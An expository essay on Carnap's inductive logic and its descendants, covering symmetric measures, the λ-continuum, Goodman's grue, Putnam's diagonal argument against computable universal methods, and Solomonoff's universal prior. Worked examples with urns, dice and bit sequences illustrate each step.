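# Carnap's Inductive Logic and Its Relation to Machine Priors

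## What Carnap set out to define

Inductive logic is the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion that it does not prove. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher, spent most of his time from 1942 until his death trying to make the subject as exact as deductive logic. His main book on it, *Logical Foundations of Probability*, came out in 1950, and *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* followed in 1952. According to *Carnap on Probability and Induction* (2024), his views continued to change over the next two decades, more than many readers noticed.

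Carnap wanted a rule that takes any hypothesis and any body of evidence, both written in a specified language, and returns a number for how far the evidence supports the hypothesis. The rule had to be fixed before any observations were made. Designers of learning machines need something similar, because a machine must start with some probabilities before it receives any data. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) recounts that Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed starting probabilities for a machine that predicts sequences of symbols, was a student in Chicago while Carnap was there and took ideas from their conversations.

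### Why a reasoner needs a prior

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates conditional probability with a factory whose three engines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% respectively are faulty. The probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e, written P(h | e), is P(h and e) divided by P(e). Here e is that an item is faulty, and h is that a particular engine made it. The engines make 40, 40 and 120 faulty items a day, 200 in all, so the probabilities that a faulty item came from each engine are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

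Before noticing the fault, the reasoner gave the three engines probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. These starting values strongly affect the result. If they had been 1/3 each, the same faulty item would have led to probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Here the starting values came from production figures, which are also evidence. One can ask what the reasoner believed before reading the figures, and repeat the question for any evidence behind that belief. But a reasoner who learns only by conditional probability must have started somewhere. The reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities assigned before taking any evidence into account. Evidence cannot supply these probabilities, because the formula needs values for P(h and e) and P(e) before e can change anything.

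### Two concepts of probability

Carnap thought that much of the quarrel over probability came from using one word for two concepts. *On Inductive Logic* (1945) separates "probability1", the degree to which one sentence confirms another, from "probability2", the long-run relative frequency of a property. Keynes and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed theories of the first, and Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach proposed theories of the second. Carnap called the controversy between the two camps futile, because science needs both concepts and a theory of one does not compete with a theory of the other.

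*Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of probability with three observers of the same die. The first knows only that the die is a perfect cube. The second also knows that it is heavily loaded towards one face, but not which one. The third knows that the load favours the ace. The inductive probability of an ace on the next throw is 1/6 for the first two observers and higher for the third. The statistical probability, which is the die's long-run frequency of aces, is the same for all three. The second observer knows that the six faces will not come up equally often, but has no reason to bet on one rather than another.

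Carnap's inductive logic is only about degree of confirmation, usually called logical probability. He held that, given a hypothesis and the evidence, logical analysis and calculation alone can settle a claim about degree of confirmation. People test claims about frequency, by contrast, through experiments such as throwing a die.

### From Keynes's relation to Carnap's rules

The idea that evidence might partly entail a conclusion is older than Carnap's work. In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) argued that probability is a relation between two sets of propositions, the evidence and the conclusion. He thought that calling a proposition probable without naming the evidence made as little sense as calling a place distant without saying from where. But he held that once the evidence is given, the degree of support is objective and doesn't depend on anyone's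 opinion. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), reviewing the book, compared this relation to implication. If p implies q, believing p justifies an equally strong belief in q, but in many other cases it justifies only a weaker one.

Keynes held that the relation cannot be analyzed in simpler terms, and wrote of people "correctly perceiving" it when they judge that evidence supports a theory. Frank Ramsey, still an undergraduate at Cambridge, replied in a 1922 review that we neither perceive such relations nor grasp them intellectually, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* reports. The objection is hard to answer because Keynes himself had written that accepting his view depends on "a reflective judgment on the true character of the concept". A reader who reflects and finds no such relation gets little further help from him in working out the degree.

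Carnap's method, which he called explication, is to take a vague concept already in use, replace it with an exact one that obeys explicit rules, and see how well the replacement serves. This does not require anyone to see the probability relation. In *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, Maher defends a project close to Carnap's and points out that if a stipulative definition specifies the probabilities, nobody can object, as Ramsey did, that they do not exist.

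One can still object that the definition is a bad one, and judging that objection takes intuition. Carnap judged candidate rules partly by whether their results looked right. He defended one constraint in the 1950 book by writing that "we should find it entirely implausible" for a reasoner to violate it. So he still relied partly on Keynes's reflective judgment, but he applied it to the choice of rules. This is an improvement because two people who disagree about a stated rule can at least work out what follows from it and argue about that.

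### Four individuals and sixteen possibilities

The rules apply to a language with a fixed vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates them with a language that has one predicate, B, and names for four individuals, a, b, c and d. The individuals could be four balls from an urn, and B could mean "is black".

A state-description is a sentence that specifies whether each basic predicate applies to each individual. In a language with one predicate, B, and four individuals, a, b, c and d, one state-description is "B(a) and B(b) and not-B(c) and B(d)". Each individual either is B or is not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state-descriptions, and exactly one of them is true. This count is correct only if different names stand for different individuals. In a language with several predicates, the predicates must also be logically independent. If one meant "red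 all over" and another "green all over", some of the combinations would be contradictions.

Some state-descriptions differ only by an exchange of individuals. Exchanging c and d in the example above puts "not-B(d)" in place of "not-B(c)", but there are still three Bs and one non-B. Carnap used "or" to join all the state-descriptions that such exchanges can turn into one another, and called the result a structure-description. The small language has five structure-descriptions.

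| Individuals that are B | State-descriptions in the structure-description |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 |

Carnap defined partial entailment in terms of the ranges of sentences. The range of a sentence is the set of state-descriptions in which it holds. For example, the range of "B(a) and B(b)" contains four state-descriptions, because B may be true or false of each of c and d. A sentence e entails h when the whole range of e lies inside the range of h. If only part of it does, e partially entails h. A degree of confirmation of 3/4 means that three quarters of the range of e lies inside the range of h.

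### Measuring the ranges

Three quarters by what measure? One could simply count state-descriptions, but that already assumes that they all deserve equal weight. Carnap began with something more general. A regular measure m gives every state-description a positive number, and the numbers sum to 1. For any other sentence, m is the sum of the weights of the state-descriptions in its range, and for a contradiction it is 0. The share of e's range that lies inside h's range is then

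c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e),

provided that e is not a contradiction. (The letter c has two uses here. In B(c) it names an individual, and in c(h, e) it is the confirmation function.)

This is the formula for conditional probability with m in place of P. If e is a tautology, and so carries no information, m(e) is 1 and c(h, e) equals m(h). Choosing a measure m therefore means choosing a prior.

Carnap considered the objection that a fixed measure leaves no room for experience. He replied that one could instead let the measure change. After learning e, one sets the weight of every state-description that conflicts with e to zero and divides the remaining weights by m(e) so that they sum to 1 again. This gives the same degrees of confirmation as keeping the measure fixed.

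Carnap required every state-description to have a positive weight. A state-description with weight zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. The requirement also ties c to deductive logic, since in a finite language c(h, e) is 1 only when e entails h, and 0 only when e contradicts h.

Regularity does little to fix the values of c between 0 and 1. Suppose the first three balls turn out black, white and black, so that e is "B(a) and not-B(b) and B(c)", and let h be the prediction that the fourth is black too. Only two state-descriptions agree with e, one with B(d) and one with not-B(d). If the first has a weight of 0.09 and the second 0.01, c(h, e) is 0.9. If the weights are swapped, it is 0.1. Both measures are regular as long as the other fourteen state-descriptions share the remaining 0.9 and each has a positive weight. Other regular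 measures give every other value strictly between 0 and 1.

### Bets and total evidence

In his 1950 book, Carnap justified the axioms of probability for degrees of confirmation by interpreting those degrees in terms of betting. If a hypothesis h has probability 3/5 on someone's evidence, he explained, it would be unreasonable for that person to bet on h at odds higher than 3 to 2. This means they should pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if h is true. The axioms he justified this way include the rule that the probabilities of h and not-h sum to 1.

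Someone who buys a ticket that pays a dollar if "B(d)" is true, and another that pays a dollar if "not-B(d)" is true, for 60 cents each, loses 20 cents whatever colour the ball is. If the two prices summed to less than a dollar, someone else could buy both tickets from this person and keep the difference, so only prices that sum to a dollar avoid a sure loss.

That is a good reason to keep one's probabilities consistent with each other, but it doesn't help in choosing between consistent sets. A person who prices the two tickets at 90 and 10 cents is as safe from a guaranteed loss as one who prices them at 10 and 90.

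Applying degrees of confirmation also requires a rule about which evidence to use. The third observer of the die knows that the load favours the ace. The probability of an ace is still 1/6 relative to the information that the die is a cube, but this observer would be foolish to bet on that basis. Carnap therefore laid down the requirement of total evidence, under which anyone who applies a degree of confirmation must take as e all the relevant evidence available.

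Deductive logic does not need a requirement of total evidence, because a valid argument stays valid when someone adds premises, but inductive support can shrink or vanish as the evidence grows. Carnap therefore placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, as a rule for using inductive logic rather than a theorem within it. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, still takes the overall support for a hypothesis to be its probability given the total evidence.

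### In what sense the results are logical

Once someone has chosen the language and m, the rules alone determine whether a sentence such as "c(h, e) = 3/5" is true, whatever the actual colours of the balls. Carnap's degrees of confirmation are logical in this sense, which is more modest than Keynes's. Keynes's relation was supposed to hold between propositions however anyone expressed them, whereas Carnap's holds between sentences of a particular language, so a different language may give a different number.

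Carnap showed that if all state-descriptions have equal weight, a hypothesis's prior can depend on how finely the language divides properties. Let h be the hypothesis that all four balls are white. In a language that sorts balls into blue and white, h is one of 16 state-descriptions, so its prior is 1/16. If blue is divided into dark blue and light blue, each ball has three possibilities, which gives 81 state-descriptions. The prior of h then drops to 1/81, even though nobody has learned anything about the balls.

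At first Carnap dealt with this by requiring the language to be complete, with enough predicates to express every qualitative attribute of the individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a language whose only predicates mean "bright" and "hot". Things in the world it describes can differ only in those two respects, and adding "hard" would change the degrees of confirmation. Completeness is hard to achieve in real science, where nobody has the full list of attributes. Carnap later dropped the requirement and asked instead that c(h, e) stay the same when someone adds further families of predicates. This protects old results from new vocabulary about other matters, but it doesn't settle whether to begin with two colours or three.

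### What remains to be fixed

Carnap also hoped that a machine could do the calculation. In a passage from 1966 that Sterkenburg quotes, he doubted that any machine could invent new scientific theories, but believed that in many cases a machine could determine the degree of confirmation of a given hypothesis on given evidence. In modern terms, he expected c to be computable, meaning that some program, given h and e, always finishes and returns the value to any requested precision. In the small language this is easy if the sixteen weights are computable. The program checks the state-descriptions one by one, adds up the weights for "e and h" and for e, and divides the first sum by the second.

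But it needs the weights, which must be positive and sum to 1. That leaves fifteen of the sixteen free, and Carnap admitted that the theory of regular measures on its own is "quite useless for application". The axioms of statistical probability also leave the values open, which does no harm because observation supplies them. But m must be chosen before the first observation, so observation cannot supply it. Carnap therefore needed further rules, defensible without appeal to experience, that would narrow the regular measures down, eventually to one.

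## Carnap's rules for assigning the probabilities

Carnap's next rule was symmetry, which requires that exchanging individuals leave probabilities unchanged. Someone who knows only that balls a and b are black has no more reason to expect that c is black than that d is. Any two state-descriptions with the same number of black balls must therefore have equal weights. In the four-ball language, this leaves four weights free instead of fifteen, because the totals for the five structure-descriptions determine all the weights, and those totals must sum to 1.

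The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had published the same requirement in 1924. Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but he had forgotten it by the late 1940s.

### Equal weights for state-descriptions

The simplest symmetric measure gives each of the sixteen state-descriptions a weight of 1/16. Carnap's name for the resulting confirmation function was c†. Suppose a and b turn out black. Four state-descriptions agree with this evidence, so its weight is 4/16. In two of the four, c is black as well. Therefore

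c†(B(c), B(a) and B(b)) = (2/16) / (4/16) = 1/2.

The probability that c is black was also 1/2 before anyone looked at a and b, so observing two black balls made no difference. Carnap showed that more evidence doesn't help either. When 100 of 101 individuals have been observed, the probability that the last one has the property is 1/2 whether 100, 50 or none of the others had it. He rejected the function as "entirely inadequate", although he thought Wittgenstein had proposed it in the *Tractatus*.

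### Equal weights for structure-descriptions

In 1945 and 1950, Carnap chose to give each structure-description the same weight and to divide that weight equally among its state-descriptions. He called the resulting confirmation function c*.

| Black balls | Weight of the structure-description | State-descriptions in it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 4 | 1/20 |
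| 2 | 1/5 | 6 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |

Suppose again that a and b are black. The four state-descriptions that agree with this have weights of 1/5, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/30, which sum to 1/3. The two in which c is also black have weights of 1/5 and 1/20, which sum to 1/4. So c*(B(c), B(a) and B(b)) is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4.

The probability of a black ball is 1/2 before any evidence, 2/3 after one black ball and 3/4 after two. In general, if n_B of the n balls observed so far are black, the probability that the next one is black is (n_B + 1)/(n + 2). This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After a black, a white and a black ball, it gives 3/5.

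Laplace applied his rule to any property, and Carnap pointed out that this leads to contradictions. If balls can be black or white and also heavy or light, there are four kinds of ball, and Laplace's rule would give each kind a starting probability of 1/2. c* gives each kind 1/4 instead. With k kinds, c* gives a probability of (n_i + 1)/(n + k) that the next ball is of kind i, where n_i of the n balls observed so far are of that kind.

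c* allows learning because it gives uniform collections more initial weight. The state-description in which all four balls are black has six times the weight of any state-description with two black and two white. Earlier defenders of induction had often assumed that nature is in fact uniform. Carnap offered c* to replace that assumption, because c* is a definition and makes no claim about the world.

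Carnap thought there were compelling reasons for symmetry, but he admitted that they did not extend to equal weights for structure-descriptions. Names of individuals are logically alike, whereas structure-descriptions plainly differ from one another. He liked the simplicity of c* but did not regard it as a sufficient reason, and wrote that he could justify the choice "only by the consequences to which the definition leads". He therefore based the symmetry on logic as he understood it, but based the equal weights, which produce learning, on his judgment of the results.

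### Why symmetry does not force learning

The function c† is regular and symmetric, and a reasoner who uses it never learns. In a finite language, a symmetric measure can even make one ball's being black lower the probability that another is black. Suppose the structure-description with two black and two white balls has a weight of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each. The probability that b is black is then 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.35 once a is found to be black. This is sensible for a bag that almost certainly holds two balls of each colour.

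If the language has names for infinitely many individuals, symmetry does guarantee that observing a black ball never lowers the probability of another. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti helps explain why. Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* that any symmetric measure on an infinite sequence of two-valued observations matches the beliefs of someone watching tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Different symmetric measures correspond to different probabilities for the possible biases. With c†, the observer is certain that the coin is fair, so no run of heads changes the probability of heads on the next toss. With c*, the observer spreads probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, so each head shifts some of it towards the higher biases.

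Carnap, at least in his early work, regarded symmetry as a requirement of rationality for anyone who lacks information about the individuals. De Finetti regarded it as a personal judgment about the situation that already presupposes some knowledge. A person who thinks that the order of the tosses matters should not adopt it.

### The λ-continuum

In 1952 Carnap widened c* into a family of functions that differ in how quickly they respond to evidence. Suppose a language sorts individuals into k kinds, and n_i of the n individuals observed so far are of kind i. The probability that the next one is of kind i is

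(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ is zero, a positive number or infinity. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), gives a helpful way to read the formula. One adds to the real sample an imaginary sample of λ individuals, divided equally among the kinds, and then takes the relative frequency in the two together. While the real sample is small compared with λ, the imaginary one dominates. Here are the probabilities that the next ball is black when there are two kinds and 90% of the balls observed so far were black.

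| λ | 9 of 10 black | 90 of 100 black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An infinite λ gives c†, and λ = k gives c*, so the second row is Laplace's rule. With λ = 0, the prediction is the observed frequency. This is unreasonable for very small samples, because after a single black ball it gives probability 1 to the next ball being black. It also breaks the rule of regularity, since every state-description with balls of both colours gets a weight of zero.

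The formula rests on W. E. Johnson's sufficientness postulate, which says that the probability that the next individual is of kind i depends only on n_i and n, not on how the other observations divide among the other kinds. Johnson's main work on this appeared only after his death and had gaps in its proofs, which the statistician Sandy Zabell later closed. According to Huttegger, if one assumes symmetry, regularity and this postulate, either observations never change the probabilities or the probabilities have the form (n_i + α_i)/(n + the sum of all the α's), with a fixed number α_i for each kind. If one also treats the kinds equally, every α is λ/k. In de Finetti's terms, this amounts to a Dirichlet distribution over the possible frequencies, a standard prior in Bayesian statistics.

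The postulate adds no constraint when there are only two kinds, because n_B and n already determine how many balls were white. Paris therefore states the result in *An Observation on Carnap's Continuum and Stochastic Independencies* for languages with at least two predicates, which give at least four kinds. For balls that are only black or white, one has to assume the form of the formula outright.

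### Choosing λ

The most accurate value of λ depends on how uniform the world is. Carnap measured accuracy by the average squared error in estimates of frequencies. If there are two kinds of ball and 90% are black, the best λ is about 0.56. It is infinite if half are black and 0 if all are. But calculating the best λ requires knowing the proportion of black balls, which is the quantity being estimated.

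In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a tool, which a person may replace after a period of unsatisfactory use "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". But a method's past performance is itself evidence. Someone who concludes that a method will keep doing well because it has done well so far is already reasoning inductively, and needs a method for that. Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines, so that a buyer must already know which one to read in order to find out which one to read. By 1963 Carnap had retreated from his comparison with tools. He still allowed people to choose a method in light of particular experiences, but he thought it better to choose on principle, from within a theoretical framework already adopted.

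Lewis proposed a test that at least excludes some methods. The test uses a method to estimate the accuracy of every method in the family, including itself. If a rival gets a higher estimate, anyone who trusts the original method has reason to abandon it. Lewis called a method "immodest" if it gives no rival a higher estimate than itself. He thought immodesty was necessary for a trustworthy method but not sufficient, since a fortune-teller's crystal ball may also indicate that crystal balls are reliable.

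Lewis applied the test to Carnap's family, using Carnap's measure of accuracy, and proved that exactly one λ passes on any given sample. But that λ is 0 whenever the sample is empty or contains only one kind. The empty sample matters most here, because anyone choosing a prior has no observations yet. To pass the test, they would have to be certain, before seeing anything, that any two individuals are of the same kind.

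Lewis kept the test and blamed the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman then suggested that an estimate of accuracy should disregard circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. Lewis (1974) reports in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that, with this change, every λ passes the test on any evidence. The test therefore no longer forces the absurd choice of λ = 0, but it also no longer helps anyone choose a value.

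### The probability of a universal law

Scientists often describe laws as well confirmed, but c* gives the law that all balls are black a prior probability of zero in an infinite universe, and evidence cannot then raise it. The probability that the first n balls are all black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) and shrinks towards zero as n grows. In a finite universe of N balls, the law has a probability of (s + 1)/(N + 1) if the first s are black. After 100 black balls, this is about 0.1 when N is 1,000 and about 0.0001 when N is a million.

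Every positive λ leads to the same zero. Only λ = 0 avoids it, at the price of certainty after one observation.

Carnap replied that people rarely need the probability of a law. An engineer who calls the laws of mechanics reliable means that this bridge will not be a counterexample, or perhaps that no bridge built in the next thousand years will be, rather than that the laws hold without exception throughout space and time. Carnap therefore proposed to measure a law's reliability by the probability that its next instance conforms to it. If 100 balls have been observed and all were black, the probability that the next is black is 101/102, or about 0.99, however large the universe is.

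This may be enough for building bridges, but it fails as an account of support for laws, because a law can score well after it has been refuted. Suppose we have observed 999 black balls and one white ball. The law that all balls are black is now false, yet its score, the probability that the next ball is black, is 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. This is higher than the score of a law with 100 instances and no exceptions.

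The alternative is to change the prior, as the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka did in a system published in 1966. His system first assigns probabilities to hypotheses about which kinds exist, then divides them among individual cases. A second parameter controls how readily a reasoner accepts that the kinds observed so far are the only ones. Theo Kuipers developed such systems further in the 1970s. More recently, Holm (2013) obtained positive probabilities for laws with a rule that revises the inductive method as evidence comes in.

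A simple repair for the two-colour case gives "all balls are black" and "no balls are black" a prior of 0.1 each and distributes the remaining 0.8 as c* would. After n black balls and no others, the law that all balls are black has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 9), which is 0.58 after ten balls and 0.93 after a hundred. But if the two special hypotheses start at 0.001 each, the law reaches only 0.09 after a hundred. Symmetry does not determine these starting values, so someone has to choose them.

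Zabell traced the original zero to Johnson's postulate. Suppose balls can be black, red or white. The postulate requires the probability that the next ball is white to be the same after ten black balls as after five black and five red ones, because neither sample of ten contains a white ball. An unbroken run of one colour therefore cannot count as special evidence. Zabell relaxed the postulate just enough to allow for such runs, and obtained a family of methods that differs from Carnap's only in confirming universal laws. The zero therefore looks like a side effect of a convenient assumption rather than a limit on inductive logic. This fits the conclusion of Maher's *Explication of Inductive Probability* (2010) that the common criticisms of Carnap's system are either spurious or not fundamental.

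### Grue and the choice of predicates

Nelson Goodman's objection is harder to answer, because it applies before anyone has chosen a formula. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) imagines drawing a marble from a bowl on each of 99 days, ending on VE Day, the day in 1945 when the war in Europe ended. Every marble is red. A marble is S if it is drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red. All 99 marbles are therefore also S.

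If a language's only predicate is "red", c* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble is red, but if the only predicate is S, it gives the same probability that the next marble is S, and therefore not red. Since basic predicates must be logically independent, "red" and S cannot both be basic in one language, but this requirement does not determine which of the two languages to use. In 1955 Goodman gave the problem its famous form with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green and to other things if they are blue. All emeralds examined before that time are both green and grue.

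Carnap replied in 1947 that the basic predicates must stand for simple properties. He separated purely qualitative properties, such as a shade of blue, from those that refer to particular positions in space or time. S mixes the two, because its definition mentions VE Day. He held that S must not be a basic predicate, even in a language that has a single short word for it. *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* (MacBride 2021) describes the reply in detail.

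Goodman answered that he did not understand what it meant for a property to be simple in itself. Although S can be defined from "red" and a date, "red" can also be defined from S and the same date. A marble is red if someone draws it by VE Day and it is S, or if someone draws it later and it is not S. Which property is simple seems to depend on which one we start with. Carnap conceded in 1948 that he too had "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and hoped to do without it. Goodman himself proposed favouring predicates that people have often used in successful predictions, but no one could apply such a rule before having any experience.

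In his later work Carnap treated the choice between "green" and "grue" as part of choosing a language, which has to happen before inductive logic can begin. This fits his view that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language, but it means that two people who choose different languages can accept the same evidence, rules and λ and still make opposite predictions about the next marble.

### Similarity and order

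Even with the right predicates, Johnson's postulate leaves out similarities between kinds, which people ordinarily use in induction. Suppose balls are black or white and heavy or light, and someone has seen a hundred balls, all black and heavy. If the next ball is light, most people would expect it to be black. Under c*, "black and light" and "white and light" each have a probability of 1/104, so the probability that the light ball is black is 1/2. The hundred black balls have no effect because they all belong to a different kind. Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, argued that induction about the real world needs analogies of this sort, and that Carnap's λ-system is too weak to provide them.

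Carnap's last system, published in 1971 and 1980, adds two sets of parameters that make the method more realistic, but someone has to supply their values. Carnap pictured properties as regions in a space, such as colours arranged by how alike they look. The parameter γ measures the width of each region, and η measures the similarity between two regions. If someone splits blue into two shades, each shade can have half the width of blue, which keeps the starting probability of white the same. The similarities allow an observation of one colour to raise the probability of a neighbouring one.

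Symmetric measures ignore the order of observations, whatever values these parameters take. Goodman describes a machine that tosses out one ball a minute, with every third ball red. After 96 balls, most people would confidently predict two more that are not red and then a red one. Under c* that prediction has a probability of only about 0.15, because c* uses only the totals, 32 red and 64 not red. Every symmetric measure makes a red ball as likely on the next toss as on the toss two minutes later. Carnap later restricted symmetry to languages in which all names have the same logical status, which excludes names that mark positions in a series. A reasoner who wants to predict a series therefore needs some other way to set the weights.

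## Putnam's objection and Solomonoff's universal prior

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no way of setting the weights would be good enough. In a paper he wrote in the mid-1950s and published in 1963, he set out to prove that Carnap's project was impossible. His proof is about series, such as a record of balls in the order they are drawn, with 1 for black and 0 for white. A prediction method takes the terms so far and gives a probability for each possible next term.

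A sequence is computable if some program prints its terms in order. Examples are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else. A method learns such a pattern if the probabilities it gives to the actual next terms converge to 1. Putnam thought an adequate method should learn every computable pattern, since scientists would eventually notice any of them. He also thought the method would be useless unless people could calculate its results.

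No method can meet both conditions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any computable method and calculate the probability it gives to a 1 as the first term. If this is at most 1/2, make the first term 1. Otherwise make it 0, which then has a probability below 1/2. Choose the second term in the same way, given the first, and continue for ever. These instructions amount to a program, so the sequence is computable. But the method never gives the actual next term a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern. (If a program can only approximate the method's probabilities, it may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly 1/2. It can still always choose a term with a probability below 0.6, which is enough for the proof.)

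Here is the start of the sequence that defeats c*, Carnap's function from 1950.

| Position | Probability of a 1 under c* | Term chosen | Probability of that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

Most people would notice the alternation within a dozen terms, but c* never reflects it because it uses only the number of times each outcome has occurred. One could repair c* by reserving some probability for alternating sequences, but the repaired method would also be computable, so the same construction would produce another sequence on which it fails.

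Putnam's original second condition was weaker than computability. He required only that, at any point, one can compute how many more black balls in a row would raise the probability of another black ball above 1/2. His proof builds a sequence by adding that many black balls, then a white one, and repeating. The method therefore predicts wrongly infinitely often, though not necessarily at every step. For c*, one black ball is enough each time, so this construction also gives 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

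### Putnam's alternative and Carnap's reply

Putnam thought science escapes the problem because scientists propose theories. He described a method that lists hypotheses in the order people propose them and predicts with the first one that fits all the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone proposes it, the method will eventually settle on it, because the data will refute each false hypothesis ahead of it. Putnam found it incredible that a fixed rule could go from observations to the best predictions without any theories. If it could, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)."

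Putnam's alternative to a confirmation function works only if someone proposes the right hypothesis. Suppose a program supplies the hypotheses, and each makes a definite prediction at every step. The method is then computable, so some computable pattern defeats it, and the program will never generate that pattern. His method therefore has an advantage over a confirmation function only if people can propose hypotheses that no single program would generate.

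Carnap replied that his systems covered only simple languages for describing observations. He agreed with Putnam that science needs theories, and concluded that someone should construct a new inductive logic for a theoretical language. This reply doesn't answer Putnam's proof, which uses only one predicate and names for successive positions. A richer language would presumably contain those too, so a computable method for that language would still fail on some computable sequence.

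Carnap also pointed out that his published methods assumed no order among individuals. Sterkenburg considers this a weak defence, because Carnap had acknowledged that inductive logic would eventually have to deal with order. Carnap had a better reply to Putnam's example of a pattern, in which red occupies the prime-numbered positions. He answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and he wanted to consider only laws of "finite span", in which each term depends on a fixed number of terms just before it. A computable method can learn every exact law of that kind, including the alternation that defeats c*. With this reply Carnap gives up Putnam's first condition, and whether that matters depends on whether a method of induction ought to be universal.

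Carnap did not fully accept the second condition either. He wrote in 1950 that c is not computable in general, because inductive logic includes deductive logic, and no program can decide every question of deductive logic in a rich language. He expected c to be computable only for restricted classes of cases.

### Solomonoff's debt to Carnap

Ray Solomonoff wanted the universal method that Putnam had argued against. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he entered the University of Chicago in 1946, where Carnap taught him philosophy and probability. Carnap's archive has four pages of technical notes from March 1951 with Ray Solomonoff's name at the top. They contain calculations for a measure based on Claude Shannon's theory of information, which relates the amount of information in a message to its improbability. Sterkenburg found no evidence that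 Carnap read Solomonoff's later work.

Solomonoff cited *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1964 and described his problem in its terms. He wanted to calculate c(a, T), the degree of confirmation that a long sequence T gives to the hypothesis that a comes next. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, he called his method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap" and explained that both methods assign a probability to every possible string of symbols and calculate predictions from those probabilities. He thought Carnap's function could handle only the regularities found in repeated independent trials, such as coin tosses, and he wanted one that could handle any regularity someone could describe.

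Solomonoff's approach added the universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine when given a description of it. He learned about Turing machines in the 1950s from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence. He then got the idea for how to solve what Grace Solomonoff calls "Carnap's problem" from Noam Chomsky's work on grammars. His first report on the theory appeared in February 1960, three years before Putnam's paper. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gave a fuller account, proposing several models and, according to its abstract, presenting few rigorous results. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin supplied a rigorous version around 1970.

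### Random programs

Levin's version uses a machine that reads bits (0s and 1s) one at a time and prints bits as it goes. It cannot erase what it has printed. The machine is universal, so with a suitable input it can run any program. Solomonoff's universal prior M gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x when a fair coin toss determines each input bit.

A particular input of length L comes up with a probability of 2^(−L). Therefore

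M(x) = the sum of 2^(−L) over the shortest inputs whose output begins with x.

An input is "shortest" here if it makes the machine print x and no shorter initial part of it does. This avoids counting the same coin tosses twice, since the machine also prints x on any continuation of such an input. Suppose the only shortest inputs for some x were 01, 1100 and 11010. Then M(x) would be 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.34. There are actually infinitely many, but each long one adds very little.

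Predictions are conditional probabilities, as they were for Carnap. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

Suppose a 10-bit program prints 1s forever. The coin tosses produce this program with probability 1/1,024, so M gives a run of n ones a probability of at least 1/1,024 for every n. M's value never rises as the run gets longer and never falls below 1/1,024, so the ratio between successive values approaches 1, which means that the probability of another 1 approaches 1. The law that every term is a 1 also keeps a positive probability. Under c*, the run's probability is only 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero as n grows, so the law has probability zero.

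This works for any computable sequence. If a 14-bit program prints 1, 0, 1, 0, …, every initial part of that sequence has a probability of at least 1/16,384. Putnam's prime-number pattern needs a longer program, so it starts with a smaller prior probability, but M learns it in the same way.

### A limit on total loss

A standard score for a prediction is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the prediction gave to the term that occurred. Lower scores are better: the score is 0 bits when p is 1, one bit when p is 1/2 and two bits when p is 1/4. The scores over a whole sequence add up to the base-2 logarithm of one over the sequence's prior probability, because that prior probability is the product of the successive values of p.

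On the alternating sequence, c* loses at least one bit per term, so it has lost at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 terms. If a 14-bit program prints the sequence, M loses at most 14 bits, however long the sequence continues. M can therefore give the actual term a probability of 1/2 or less at most 14 times.

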